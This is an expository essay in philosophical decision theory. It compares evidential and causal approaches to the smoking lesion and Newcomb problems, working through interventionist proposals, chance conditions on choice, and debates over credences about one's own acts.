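In the last column, someone certain of having the lesion has a 90% risk whether or not they smoke, so the evidential formula favours smoking, as it does for someone certain of not having it. Jeffrey takes this as support for the common judgement that a smoker who believed Fisher would be foolish to quit. With the figures used here, though, you would have to be nearly certain for the formula to favour smoking. At 90% confidence that you have the lesion, the risk of cancer is still 89.5% if you smoke and 29.6% if you don't. Smoking becomes the better choice only when that gap falls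 below ten points, which happens at about 99.3% confidence. Jeffrey accepts that you won't reach either extreme unless you somehow become sure which gene you have.

Jeffrey goes further and concludes from the upper limit on P(smoke) that this is not a real decision problem. If your genes commit you to smoking with a probability of 0.9 or 0.5, as in his version of Fisher's hypothesis, then you cannot choose a probability of 1, and you are trying to find out how your mind is already made up. He compares Newcomb problems in general to Escher's staircase, where every step looks possible but the whole is not. This seems too quick, because a 95% smoking rate among people with the lesion is compatible with each of them making a firm decision, and someone who has just decided can be nearly certain of what she will do even if an observer an hour earlier could not have been.

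Joyce calls the two main policies free and constrained updating. Free updating keeps the probabilities of states given acts (the second column of figures), while constrained updating keeps the probabilities of acts given states (the last column). He illustrates them with the philosopher Andy Egan's case in which you are considering shooting a tyrant. Thirty per cent of people have a lesion that would make them miss. The lesion also gives many of them the nerve to shoot, so 70% of people with it shoot, compared with 10% of people without it. Killing the tyrant is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and doing nothing is worth 0.

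Even a causalist has to decide how to update here, because the lesion affects what shooting would achieve. At first, shooting has a causal expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But as you lean towards shooting, you become more confident that you have the lesion, which lowers the expected utility of shooting. Joyce argues that you should not act until your credences stop changing, which happens when you are 50% confident that you have the lesion and both options are worth 0. You reach this point when your credence that you will shoot is 0.6 under free updating, or 0.4 under constrained updating.

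Joyce connects free updating with the view that your will is independent of earlier causes. A free updater reasons that she must be more likely to shoot than other people, with or without the lesion. A constrained updater reasons that she is no different from other people, and that if she lacks the lesion, her chance of shooting is still 10%. Joyce prefers the constrained policy for this case but says he has no principled argument against free updating. However, free updating may not require believing that the will is independent. If you see a stranger light a cigarette, you become certain that she smokes whether or not she has the lesion, and you keep P(cancer | smoke) at 0.8555, without concluding that her will is free of the lesion's influence.

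Changing the conditional probabilities does not always make the two decision theories agree, either. In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1990) considers models in which these probabilities shift gradually until one act reaches probability 1. Probabilities conditional on the rejected act are then undefined, because calculating them would require dividing by zero, so he compares the theories as deliberation approaches its end. He proves that no coherent model of this kind makes the theories agree from every starting point.

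In his example, you are certain that a demon has correctly predicted your choice and arranged a reward for it, worth 1 if you choose the first act and 2 if you choose the second. Your credence that the demon is wrong is zero. Raising it later would be incoherent, because someone could buy a bet on the demon's error from you for nothing now and sell it back to you at a profit then. The evidential values therefore stay at 1 and 2. If you settle on the first act anyway, its causal value is 1 and the second's is 0, because you are now sure that the demon has prepared for the first.

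The coins help explain why no single policy suits every case. Seeing a stranger smoke is like looking at a coin that someone placed from the clerk's list, so the probability to use is P(cancer | smoke). If a researcher makes people smoke or abstain according to a fresh toss, the probability to use is P(cancer). Someone deciding for herself is in neither situation, and the analogy doesn't show which is closer to hers. That depends on whether the lesion influences whatever settles her decision. An evidentialist needs to know this before choosing whether to smoke, but a causalist who accepts the dominance argument doesn't.

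## Treating the choice as an intervention

The coin example leaves open whether the lesion influences whatever determines your decision. Causal graphs make this question more exact by distinguishing a variable that follows its usual causes from one that somebody has set independently of them. Causal modellers call setting a variable in this way an intervention, and write it as do(X = x). If choosing to smoke is an intervention, smoking is no evidence that you have the lesion, so the evidential formula recommends smoking, as the causal one does. Some philosophers therefore think that evidentialists and causalists disagree about what a choice is rather than how to make one.

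### How an intervention cuts an arrow

In a causal graph, each variable depends on its direct causes and on an error term, which stands for everything left out of the graph that affects that variable alone. Smoking depends on the lesion and on whatever makes 5% of people go against the usual pattern. The probabilities in the lesion case are a product of three factors:

P(lesion status, smoking, cancer) = P(lesion status) × P(smoking | lesion status) × P(cancer | lesion status)

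An intervention that makes people smoke replaces the middle factor. Smoking now has a probability of 1 with or without the lesion, so the arrow from the lesion to smoking disappears. The other two factors stay the same, because the intervention changes neither who has the lesion nor how often it leads to cancer. This operation is known as graph surgery, and it leaves the following graph:

do(smoke) → smoking  lesion → cancer

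To find the risk of cancer after the intervention, you weight the two cancer rates by how common the lesion is in the whole population:

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.455

P(cancer | do(smoke)) is 0.455, which is the overall cancer rate, whereas the rate among smokers is 0.8555. P(cancer | do(abstain)) is also 0.455, so smoking and cancer are no longer correlated after an intervention on smoking.

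Randomised trials work this way. If a researcher tosses a coin for each person to decide who smokes, and everyone complies, the lesion and cancer will each be about equally common in the two groups. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, describes a more ordinary case, in which people who take a certain substance get a disease less often than others do. One explanation is that people who care about their health both take the substance and exercise more, and the exercise protects them. If researchers pay some people to take the substance, taking it no longer indicates a special concern for health, so on this explanation the difference should disappear.

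An intervention cuts only the arrows into the variable it sets, so a trial can still detect harm that smoking causes. Suppose smoking did raise the risk of cancer for people without the lesion, from 1% to 11%. Then P(cancer | do(smoke)) would be 50.5%, and P(cancer | do(abstain)) would still be 45.5%. The five-point difference would be the effect of smoking.

You can't calculate what an intervention would do from frequencies alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the do notation, shows this with invented figures for a drug in *Simpson’s Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*:

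| Recoveries | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 18 of 30 | 2 of 10 | 20 of 40 |
| Did not take it | 7 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 16 of 40 |

Overall, 50% of those who took the drug recovered, compared with 40% of those who didn't. But men recovered less often with the drug than without it (60% against 70%), and so did women (20% against 30%). The drug looks helpful only because most who took it were men, who recover more often whether or not they take it. If everyone took it, 40% would recover, and if nobody took it, 50% would.

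If the two columns instead divide people by blood pressure, and the drug itself changes blood pressure, then that change is part of the drug's effect. The overall comparison is then the right one, and it shows that the drug helps. The numbers are the same as when the columns were men and women, but the right decision is different. Pearl concludes that causal assumptions have to guide the decision. The 45.5% figure for smoking likewise depends on stipulating that the lesion causes smoking and that smoking does not cause cancer.

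### The Causal Markov Condition

The assumption that connects a causal graph with probabilities is the Causal Markov Condition. It holds that once you know a variable's direct causes, the only other variables in the graph that can tell you more about it are its effects. Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, explains what this implies for any two variables. They must be independent unless one causes the other, they share a common cause, or you already know about something that both of them cause. (The graph must include every common cause of the variables in it.)

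Stern adds the intervention to the smoking graph as a variable of its own:

intervention → smoking ← lesion → cancer

The intervention causes neither the lesion nor cancer, and nothing in the graph causes the intervention. The intervention and the lesion both cause smoking, but while you are deciding, you don't know whether you will smoke. So the condition implies that intervening to smoke gives you no evidence about the lesion or cancer. It doesn't imply this about smoking itself, because the lesion causes both smoking and cancer.

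Knowing that a common effect occurred can correlate causes that were independent. In Stern's example, Fiona eats lunch at one restaurant and dinner at another, and the two have separate suppliers. Whether the lunch was contaminated is normally no evidence about the dinner. But if Fiona has food poisoning the next day and finds out that the lunch was safe, she should suspect the dinner.

An intervention can be correlated with something it doesn't affect if the agent has foreknowledge of its results. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern imagines a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. The cause could be smoking or a more dangerous genetic condition. Suppose for simplicity that babies are underweight exactly when they have the condition or their mother smoked, and that one in ten has the condition. Given the oracle's prediction, the probability that her baby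 has the condition is 10% if she intervenes to smoke and 100% if she intervenes to abstain. The evidential formula could therefore advise her to smoke, even though smoking can't change the baby's genes. So an intervention is sure to be independent of what it doesn't affect only when the agent knows nothing about its later effects. In the lesion case, you have no such knowledge.

### One formula for both camps

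Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, use this framework to reinterpret the dispute between evidentialists and causalists. They distinguish conditioning on an event from conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Both camps could use the evidential formula and get different answers by putting different events into it:

| | Condition on the act | Condition on an intervention |
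|---|---|---|
| Risk of cancer if you smoke | 85.55% | 45.5% |
| Risk of cancer if you abstain | 5.45% | 45.5% |
| Value of smoking | 74.45 | 114.5 |
| Value of abstaining | 144.55 | 104.5 |

The last column has the same values as the causal formula. On this account, causalists and evidentialists both maximise conditional expected utility, but causalists believe that choosing is intervening, while evidentialists believe that the choice still has its usual causes. In a passage that Stern quotes, Glymour and Meek explain that the camps recommend different acts because "they differ about whether an action is an intervention". They don't say that choices are always interventions. They advise finding out how your choice comes about and then conditioning on the appropriate event.

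This result would be attractive because it would preserve both the evidentialist's principle that you should do whatever makes good outcomes most probable and the causalist's advice to smoke. The remaining disagreement would be about how choices come about, and evidence could in principle settle it. *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock 2015) extends the proposal to people who consult crystal balls or travel in time.

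One technical difficulty is whether P(cancer | do(smoke)) is a conditional probability. Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities of a certain kind. Stern points out that Glymour and Meek give the intervention variable an "off" value, for cases where nobody intervenes, and treat it as actually off. Intervening to smoke then has probability zero, so the usual definition of conditional probability would require dividing by zero. The question becomes what would be likely if you did something you are certain you are not doing, which is much closer to Gibbard and Harper's version of causal decision theory than to Jeffrey's evidential theory. The evidential formula applies in its ordinary sense only if you give intervening a positive probability.

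### An act seen from outside and from inside

Pearl has no doubt that deciding is intervening. He draws two graphs for the same act. In the first, arrows point into the act, and he labels it an explained reaction. An observer who sees a stranger smoking would use this graph. In the second, those arrows are gone and the act is a decision. Pearl thinks you should use this graph while you deliberate. He puts the rule in verse, warning that evidence from an act about the motives behind it "should never be used to help one decide" whether to perform that act.

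In *Causation and Decision Theory*, Pearl (2021) argues that ordinary conditioning gives absurd advice. Patients who followed it, he says, would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less probable, and people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. He thinks structural causal models, the equations behind graphs like those above, settle the debate.

These examples are less damaging to evidentialists than Pearl suggests. If you push a barometer's needle down by hand, you know why it is low, so its position is no longer evidence about the weather, and the evidential formula gives you no reason to push it. Patients usually know how ill they feel before they decide whether to see a doctor, so staying at home may be no further evidence about their health. Neither example shows what to do when your choice is still evidence after you account for everything you know, as it is assumed to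 be in the lesion case.

Pearl also accepts that free will is an illusion. He wants a computational explanation of how the illusion arises, what it is useful for, and whether the distortion it produces is harmless. If it is an illusion, the graph with no arrows into the choice is false of the person deciding, though it may still be useful for working out what her act would cause. In most decisions the distortion is harmless because the causes of her choice don't affect what she cares about. In the lesion case they do, and the false graph gives a 45.5% risk for both acts, while the true graph gives 85.55% for one and 5.45% for the other. Pearl can answer that 85.55% and 5.45% are forecasts for an observer and have no place in deliberation. But that is already the causalist's position, so the two graphs represent it without giving evidentialists a new reason to accept it.

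### When you may or may not be intervening

You might not know whether your choice is an intervention. Let q be the probability that something unconnected with the lesion settles your choice, with even odds of smoking and abstaining. Otherwise, the lesion influences your choice in the usual way. Half of people smoke in either case, so learning that you smoke doesn't tell you which case you are in. The risks are:

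P(cancer | smoke) = 0.455q + 0.8555(1 − q)

P(cancer | abstain) = 0.455q + 0.0545(1 − q)

The difference between them is 0.801(1 − q). Since avoiding cancer is worth 100 and smoking is worth 10, the evidential formula favours abstaining when 80.1(1 − q) is greater than 10, which is true for q below about 87.5%.

| q | Risk if you smoke | Risk if you abstain | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
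|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.6% | 5.5% | 74.5 | 144.6 |
| 50% | 65.5% | 25.5% | 94.5 | 124.5 |
| 90% | 49.5% | 41.5% | 110.5 | 108.5 |
| 100% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 114.5 | 104.5 |

An evidentialist who thinks her choice is probably independent of the lesion may therefore still have to abstain. In Newcomb's problem the threshold is higher because much more money depends on the prediction. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about people who are not intervening, q must exceed 99.875% before the formula favours taking both boxes.

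The threshold for smoking also assumes that the independent process is equally likely to lead people to smoke or abstain. If it led them to smoke 90% of the time, q would have to exceed about 94.7%. This is because abstaining would then be evidence that the process had not settled your choice, and among people whose choice depends on whether they have the lesion, most who abstain don't have it.

In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern (2019) argues that people can reasonably be partly confident that they are intervening, and that Glymour and Meek's advice doesn't cover people in that position. Exceptions to a correlation don't by themselves settle how confident to be. Stern imagines a predictor who is right 95% of the time and makes mistakes only when the air pressure changes sharply. Because the weather causes all the exceptions and your intentions cause none, you should be certain that you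 are not intervening. Similarly, in the lesion case, the 5% of people who go against the pattern show that something besides the lesion affects smoking, but not that deliberation affects it independently of the lesion.

Stern also thinks that a single probability of intervening can be too crude. Suppose a girl called Moriah wants to make her skin yellowish for a Halloween costume. Yellowish skin is a sign of iron deficiency, which causes fatigue. It is also common among children who are obsessed with Halloween, whom other children tend to shun. If Moriah gives some probability to not intervening and then conditions on having yellowish skin, she will mistakenly count fatigue as a reason against the costume. Stern proposes that she condition instead on her intention to make her skin yellowish. That intention may well come from an obsession with Halloween, and so be evidence of one, but it isn't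 evidence of iron deficiency because a lack of iron doesn't cause it. In the smoking case, conditioning on your intention gives you a reason to abstain to the extent that you think the lesion influences that intention.

A causalist who wants to keep the evidential formula can resist this conclusion. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern explains the position that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, you should choose on the assumption that you are intervening, even if you are nearly certain that you are not.

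You can sometimes ignore a possibility because your choice would make no difference if it were true. When you decide whether to brake, for example, you can ignore the possibility that the brakes have failed. But even if the lesion influences your choice, that choice still determines whether you light the cigarette. If you are 99% confident that the lesion influences your choice, a definition of "genuine" is not enough to justify the advice to ignore that possibility.

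### Determined choices and muscle twitches

Schwarz thinks the word "intervention" makes the proposal look more plausible than it is. In everyday speech, anyone who picks one of two options intervenes in what happens. In a causal graph, an intervention on an act requires a cause of the act that is independent of its other causes in the graph, and the act may have no such cause.

To show this, Schwarz describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which your disposition fully determines your choice. The predictor is sometimes wrong, but only because its evidence about your disposition is imperfect. For example, if a brain scan misreads one disposition in ten, the predictor will be right 90% of the time. The graph has an error term for the prediction but none for the choice, so there is no way to intervene on the choice.

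You still have to decide how many boxes to take even if your choice has prior causes. Schwarz notes that robots face decisions too, and that many people study decision theory to program them. Almost nobody believes that a robot's choices are free of prior causes. If the causal recommendation depended on the choice being an intervention, it would not apply to robots. But causalists think a robot should take both boxes for the same reason as anyone else. Glymour and Meek could accept that the recommendation does not apply and advise the robot to take one box, but then they would no longer be explaining what causalists believe.

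A choice can also have an independent cause that doesn't help the person decide what to choose. Schwarz supposes that random electromagnetic fluctuations in people's muscles sometimes make them take one box. The fluctuations are unrelated to the disposition that the predictor detects, so they are interventions in the technical sense. Conditioning on do(one box) then amounts to conditioning on a muscle twitch. You don't control your twitches, and they don't respond to your beliefs or desires, so what would happen after a twitch is a poor guide to what you should choose.

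The same point affects the mixed case. Suppose that, with probability q, a twitch makes you smoke or abstain with even odds, whatever you have decided, and that 95% of people with the lesion decide to smoke, as do 5% of people without it. Your decision is then as strong a sign of the lesion as it would be without the twitch, but it determines whether you smoke only if no twitch occurs. Deciding to smoke rather than abstain raises the estimated risk of cancer by 80.1 percentage points and brings an expected 10(1 − q) in pleasure. An evidentialist would decide to abstain at every value of q, including those above 87.5%. That threshold applies only if the independent process is part of how you decide.

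An interventionist could therefore require the decision itself to be the intervention, which rules out twitches. But the decision would then have to be independent of the lesion, and nothing in the case guarantees that.

### When the chances are uncertain

The evidential formula may not give causal advice even to someone who is certain that her choice is an intervention. Schwarz credits this objection to Stern and gives a numerical example. Suppose you know that smoking doesn't cause cancer and that your choice is an intervention, but you are unsure of the chances. On hypothesis H1, you have a 0.9 chance of intervening to smoke and a 0.9 chance of getting cancer. On hypothesis H2, both chances are 0.1. The two events are independent on each hypothesis, and you give each hypothesis a credence of one half.

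Your credence in cancer starts at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and your credence that you will intervene to smoke is also 0.5. If you do intervene to smoke, you have done something that was much more likely on H1 than on H2. By Bayes' theorem:

P(H1 | do(smoke)) = (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

So an intervention that has no effect on cancer raises your credence in cancer from 0.5 to 0.82. If you intervene to abstain, it falls to 0.18. The hypotheses work like the unknown bias of a coin.

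The Causal Markov Condition doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the chances under each hypothesis, not to your credences when you are unsure which hypothesis is true. Stern's example in *The Chances of Choices* involves two meteorologists forecasting the same day. The first gives a chance of 0.8 to rain in New Orleans and 0.8 to bad air in Shanghai, and the second gives 0.4 to each. You know that one of them is right but have no idea which, so your credence in bad air in Shanghai should be 0.6. If you then see rain in New Orleans, you should trust the first meteorologist more, and your credence in bad air in Shanghai should rise to about 0.67.

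You could suspect that the weather in the two cities has a remote common cause. Stern replies that the example works equally well with rain in New Orleans and a European victory in the football World Cup. Others would keep both forecasts as an imprecise credence instead of averaging them. Stern thinks that averaging is at least permissible, just as you may have a credence of 0.75 in heads if a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed.

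The problem for Glymour and Meek is that the evidential formula now recommends abstaining, although you are certain that you are intervening. Using the utilities from the smoking case:

| | Value on H1 | Value on H2 | Evidential formula | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene to smoke | 70 | 150 | 78 | 110 |
| Intervene to abstain | 60 | 140 | 132 | 100 |

Smoking is better by 10 under each hypothesis. Abstaining scores higher on the evidential formula only because it is evidence for the more favorable hypothesis. An evidentialist may count that evidence in favor of abstaining, but no causalist would. So a causalist can't be just an evidentialist who believes that choices are interventions.

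The last column shows the repair that Stern proposed in 2017. It is the causal formula of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal hypotheses as the Ks and interventions as the acts:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(O | do(A) & K) × V(O)

The inner sum runs over the possible outcomes O. Because the weights P(K) are the same for every act, the evidence an act provides for a hypothesis no longer affects the calculation. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern instead tries to save the original proposal by limiting the chances that a genuine choice can have.

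Schwarz calls the 2017 formula "doubly causal" because it both uses fixed weights for the hypotheses and replaces the act with an intervention. Either device is enough in the lesion case. If you use a single hypothesis on which the lesion has a chance of one half, you need the do-operator to get a 45.5% probability of cancer given smoking instead of 85.55%. You don't need it if you treat "you have the lesion" and "you don't" as separate hypotheses with fixed weights. The lesion screens off smoking from cancer, so P(cancer | smoke & lesion) is 0.9 with or without the do-operator. The value of smoking is then 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 159 = 114.5, the same as before.

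Schwarz prefers to give each hypothesis its own causal model, because by the time you choose, you either have the lesion or you don't, just as the million is either in the box or not. The calculation then needs no interventions, so it works even for a robot whose choice is fully determined, and twitches no longer matter. Schwarz concludes that causal models are useful for describing the possible states of the world, but that decision theory doesn't need the idea of an intervention. The resulting theory is essentially that of Lewis and Skyrms.

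The do-operator still has a practical advantage when you know that smoking and cancer have a common cause but can't identify it, which makes it hard to list the hypotheses separately. If you know the chances and that smoking doesn't affect cancer, you can set P(cancer | do(smoke)) equal to the overall rate of 45.5%. This makes the calculation easier, but it doesn't show that your own choice is independent of the unknown cause.

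Schwarz's version also loses the reconciliation that made Glymour and Meek's proposal attractive. The two camps can agree about every arrow in the graph, including the one from the lesion to the choice, and still recommend different acts. They disagree about how to choose after all, because they weight the hypotheses differently.

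## What a choice must be like to be independent of its causes

Glymour and Meek hoped that treating choices as interventions would make the evidential formula agree with causal decision theory. Their proposal fails when you are unsure of the chances, because an intervention can then be evidence about something it does not affect. A defender of the proposal can respond that a choice must meet a stricter condition than having no causes in the graph. Someone deciding whether to smoke would then need a reason to think their choice meets this condition.

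### Known chances and equal chances

Stern's example of the duelling meteorologists illustrates what the higher standard has to achieve. Rain in New Orleans was evidence of bad air in Shanghai only because the two forecasters gave the rain different chances. If both had given it a chance of 0.8, the rain would not have been evidence for either forecaster over the other, and your credence in bad air would have stayed at 0.6 even though they still disagreed about Shanghai.

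Stern proves that this holds in general. Suppose you are considering several hypotheses about the chances. On each of them, X and Y are independent and X has the same chance, c. Let wᵢ be your credence in hypothesis i, and let Pᵢ(Y) be the chance of Y on that hypothesis. Then:

P(X | Y) = Σ wᵢ × c × Pᵢ(Y) / Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(Y) = c

Your credence in X before you learn about Y is also c, so Y is no evidence about X. Correlation is symmetrical, so X is no evidence about Y either.

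Stern turns this result into two possible conditions on genuine choice. Chance transparency requires you to be certain of the chance that you will choose each option, whatever that chance is. Chance indifference requires every option to have the same chance, which is one half when there are two options.

Either condition repairs the example in which intervening to smoke raised your credence in cancer to 0.82. The trouble there was that the chance of intervening to smoke was 0.9 on one hypothesis and 0.1 on the other. Suppose it is 0.7 on both, while the chance of cancer is still 0.9 on H1 and 0.1 on H2:

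P(H1 | do(smoke)) = (0.7 × 0.5) / 0.7 = 0.5

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The same calculation for abstaining also gives 0.5, so the evidential formula now gives smoking a value of 110 and abstaining a value of 100, the same values a causalist would assign. A chance of 0.7 satisfies transparency but not indifference, while 0.5 would satisfy both and leave these values unchanged.

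According to Stern in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* (2026), transparency is appealing because it fits a popular view about self-knowledge, that we know how we are likely to choose without observing ourselves. But knowing what you are about to do is different from knowing how likely you were to do it. A woman who has just decided to smoke can be sure that she will, yet have no idea whether, an hour earlier, a well-informed observer would have put the chance at 95% or 5%.

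The two conditions do not by themselves remove the correlation in the lesion case. Stern allows a chance to depend on which facts you take as given, so a past event such as developing a lesion can have a chance between zero and one. If you take nothing about your lesion as given, you know your chance of smoking is one half, because half the population smokes. Both conditions then hold, yet smoking still makes it 95% probable that you have the lesion. If you take your lesion status as given, your chance of smoking is either 95% or 5% and you don't know which, so both conditions fail. The conditions help only someone whose choice is already an intervention, and they give no reason to think that the lesion does not affect your choice.

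### Knowing an effect in advance

Transparency also doesn't help when you already know about something your choice affects. In Stern's birthweight problem, for example, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Suppose she had an even chance of intervening to smoke before the oracle spoke. In the simplified version, where one baby in ten has the genetic condition, the chance of an underweight baby was 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Given the oracle's news, the chance that she will smoke is 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91%.

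She can be certain of that figure, so her choice satisfies transparency. But smoking is still evidence that her baby doesn't have the genetic condition, because smoking would explain the low weight. Chance indifference handles this case better, since a choice with a 91% chance of going one way isn't genuine by that standard. Stern proposes that she restore even chances by deliberating as if something unconnected with her smoking or the baby's genes had caused the low weight. In causal graph terms, she updates on an intervention that produces the low weight instead of on the low weight itself.

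| | Chance that she smokes | Chance of the condition if she smokes | Chance of the condition if she abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the oracle speaks | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| After updating on the low weight | 91% | 10% | 100% |
| After updating on an intervention that produces it | 50% | 10% | 10% |

With the figures in the last row, a woman who finds smoking unpleasant has no reason to smoke, and the evidential and causal formulas give the same answer.

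This way of updating is sometimes clearly right. If a medical test finds that your lungs are already black, and black lungs stay black, you know they will be black next year and that the cigarette you are now considering didn't blacken them. The pregnant woman has no such knowledge. In the simplified version, she even knows that only smoking or the condition makes babies underweight, so she would have to deliberate on an assumption she knows is false. Stern accepts that she has no reason to believe in an independent cause, and asks her only to ignore the other possibilities while she decides.

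Stern also uses an example devised by the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga, which shows how demanding this requirement is. A burglar will choose one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random tonight and break down the door if he has to. An infallible crystal ball shows you that your door will be down tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself, which would hurt your foot a little. Nobody but you or the burglar could break it, so the chance of a burglary is one in 1,000 if you kick it down and 100% if you don't. Causal reasoning counts against kicking it, because your kick has no effect on which house the burglar chooses. Stern takes no position on whether that is good advice.

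Chance indifference has a more general problem. People often come to a choice already inclined one way by their genes, upbringing or personality. Someone who has a 60% chance of ordering coffee rather than tea would not be making a genuine choice by this standard, although we would ordinarily say she chose her drink. We might even think a choice is more fully hers when it reflects a lasting preference. In the lesion case, nobody's choice would be genuine once the chances were conditioned on whether they had the lesion.

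The reconciliation between the two camps depends on chance indifference, a view of choice that Stern doesn't claim is true. A reader who finds this view too demanding may have the start of a new argument against causal advice, and Stern doesn't object to that conclusion.

### Is there anything to decide?

Jeffrey's late work also started from the idea that earlier causes incline people to act as they do. But he doubted that a person in a Newcomb problem has a decision to make, rather than looking for a kind of choice that is independent of those causes. He argued that the genes in Fisher's hypothesis put an upper limit on how confident you can be that you will smoke. Another of his arguments concerned how much information the problem contains.

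In an ordinary decision, you start with the probabilities of various states given each act. A Newcomb problem also supplies the probabilities of the acts given each state. Jeffrey points out that together these leave no freedom in the probability of the act itself. For the lesion case, his formula is:

P(smoke) / P(abstain) = [P(smoke | lesion) × P(lesion | abstain)] / [P(abstain | lesion) × P(lesion | smoke)]

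The assumed figures give (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.95), which is 1. If you keep all four figures, your credence that you will smoke has to stay at one half. But if you decide to smoke, you become nearly certain that you will. Jeffrey concludes that the problem is badly posed as a decision, because you can't decide without giving up part of the description of your situation.

He models Newcomb's problem in a similar way, treating your choice and the predictor's forecast as random draws from the same urn, which contains tickets for one box and tickets for two boxes in an unknown proportion. If you think every proportion equally likely, the probability that the predictor drew "two boxes" is two thirds given that you draw it too and one third given that you don't. The evidential formula favours taking one box whenever the gap between these probabilities is larger than 0.001, so it favours one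 box here. The gap shrinks as you become convinced that nearly all the tickets are for two boxes. It falls to 0.001 when you are about 99.9% sure that you will take both, and beyond that point the formula favours taking both.

In this model, your opinion about what you will do changes only because your opinion about the urn changes, and the urn's contents are not up to you. Jeffrey describes someone in this position as not knowing what is moving them, rather than as undecided. His view implies that in the lesion case, the question "Should I smoke?" is replaced by "Which kind of person am I?" He still thinks a smoker who accepted Fisher's hypothesis should prefer to keep smoking, but in the way a gambler prefers one outcome of a bet.

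Joyce replied in 2007 that Jeffrey leaves out the evidence people create by deciding. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace this reply to Joyce's earlier work on self-fulfilling beliefs. If becoming confident that you will smoke helps to make you smoke, your confidence is itself evidence that you will, and you may adopt it even if the statistics suggest you won't. Under what Joyce calls the evidential autonomy thesis, a rational agent who is deliberating may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do.

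The reply is that Jeffrey's formula doesn't prevent a decision, because the four figures describe your opinions before you make up your mind. When you firmly decide to smoke, P(smoke | lesion) rises from 0.95 to 1, because you are sure that you will smoke whether or not you have the lesion. The denominator then becomes zero, so the formula no longer holds your credence at one half. P(lesion | smoke) can stay at 0.95 throughout.

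Joyce therefore preserves your ability to decide while leaving your act correlated with the lesion. Joyce needs that correlation to use Newcomb problems as counterexamples to evidential decision theory. If deciding made your act independent of the lesion, the evidential formula would recommend smoking and there would be no counterexample. Your freedom to believe what you like about your act also doesn't extend to its causes. Believing that you will abstain can help make you abstain, but believing that you have no lesion doesn't affect whether you have one.

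### Credences about your own options

Jeffrey and Joyce both assume that you can have a credence about what you will do while you are still deciding. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn rejected such credences in 1977 because he thought they had no useful role in deliberation. If smoking is the better option, being likely to smoke doesn't make it any better. Levi agreed, and added an argument about betting.

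In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) starts from the weak claim that you must regard each of two acts as a real possibility while you are choosing between them. Suppose you prefer smoking to abstaining, and someone offers you a bet that pays 100 if you smoke. You can combine either act with accepting or refusing the bet. At a price of 99, smoking with the bet is better than smoking without it, because you are sure to gain 1. The same is true at every price below 100, so if your credence is the rate at which you would bet, you must be certain that you will smoke.

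Abstaining is then no longer a real possibility for you, so by the weak claim it was never one of your options. The same would be true of every act that you consider worse than another. A rule of rational choice would have nothing to exclude, since only the best acts would be available. Levi avoids this result by accepting the strong claim that you should have no credences about which of your current options you will choose.

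The weak point is the link between credences and bets. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz argued in 2002, much as Joyce did, that your bets don't reliably reveal your credences when the offer of a bet can change what you do. If you would pay a high price for a bet that you will smoke, that may show only that you are willing to smoke and collect the money. Rabinowicz also suggested that someone who doubted whether she would go through with smoking might refuse to pay nearly 100 for the bet. Levi replies to this second point that if taking the bet and smoking is really one of her options, she has control over whether she does it and so cannot have such doubts.

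Levi's conclusion is weaker than it first appears, because he admits that a deliberating person could coherently have credences about her own acts. He calls these credences a "useless epiphenomenon" for deciding. Joyce agrees that they shouldn't serve as reasons but thinks they have another use. To see an act as under your control, you have to expect it to follow from your decision, and Joyce argues that this expectation involves credences about both the decision and the act.

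A separate difficulty is that a man who wants to do the opposite of whatever he predicts he will do must either predict wrongly or act against his wishes. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) compares this to the halting problem in computer science, where no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The difficulty doesn't stop a person with no wish to defy her own predictions from having a credence that she will smoke.

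### What happens to the correlation if you have no such credence?

Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects the main arguments for the strong claim and suggests several uses for credences about one's own options. One of Hájek's objections, which *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) discusses at length, is that if you had no credences about your options, you would also lack credences about other things that depend on them. Suppose you are deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq. If you have no credence about where you will go, you can't have one about whether she will worry.

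The same thing would happen with the lesion. If you keep the two conditional probabilities from the assumed figures, then:

P(lesion) = 0.95 × P(smoke) + 0.05 × P(abstain)

Without a value for P(smoke), you have no value for P(lesion), which the causal formula needs to value smoking at 114.5 and abstaining at 104.5. If you set P(lesion) at one half anyway, the equation requires P(smoke) to be one half too, so you have a credence about your own act. A causalist could still use the dominance argument, since smoking is better by 10 whatever P(lesion) is.

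Evidentialists might seem to be in a worse position, because the usual definition of P(lesion | smoke) divides by P(smoke). But this definition is optional. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose work in the 1920s is an early source of the view that Levi defends, thought that you can have a degree of belief in one thing given another without any definite degree of belief in the other. You could be 95% confident that you have the lesion on the supposition that you smoke, and leave open how likely you are to smoke. The evidential formula needs nothing more:

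V(smoke) = 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 159 = 74.45

V(abstain) = 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 149 = 144.55

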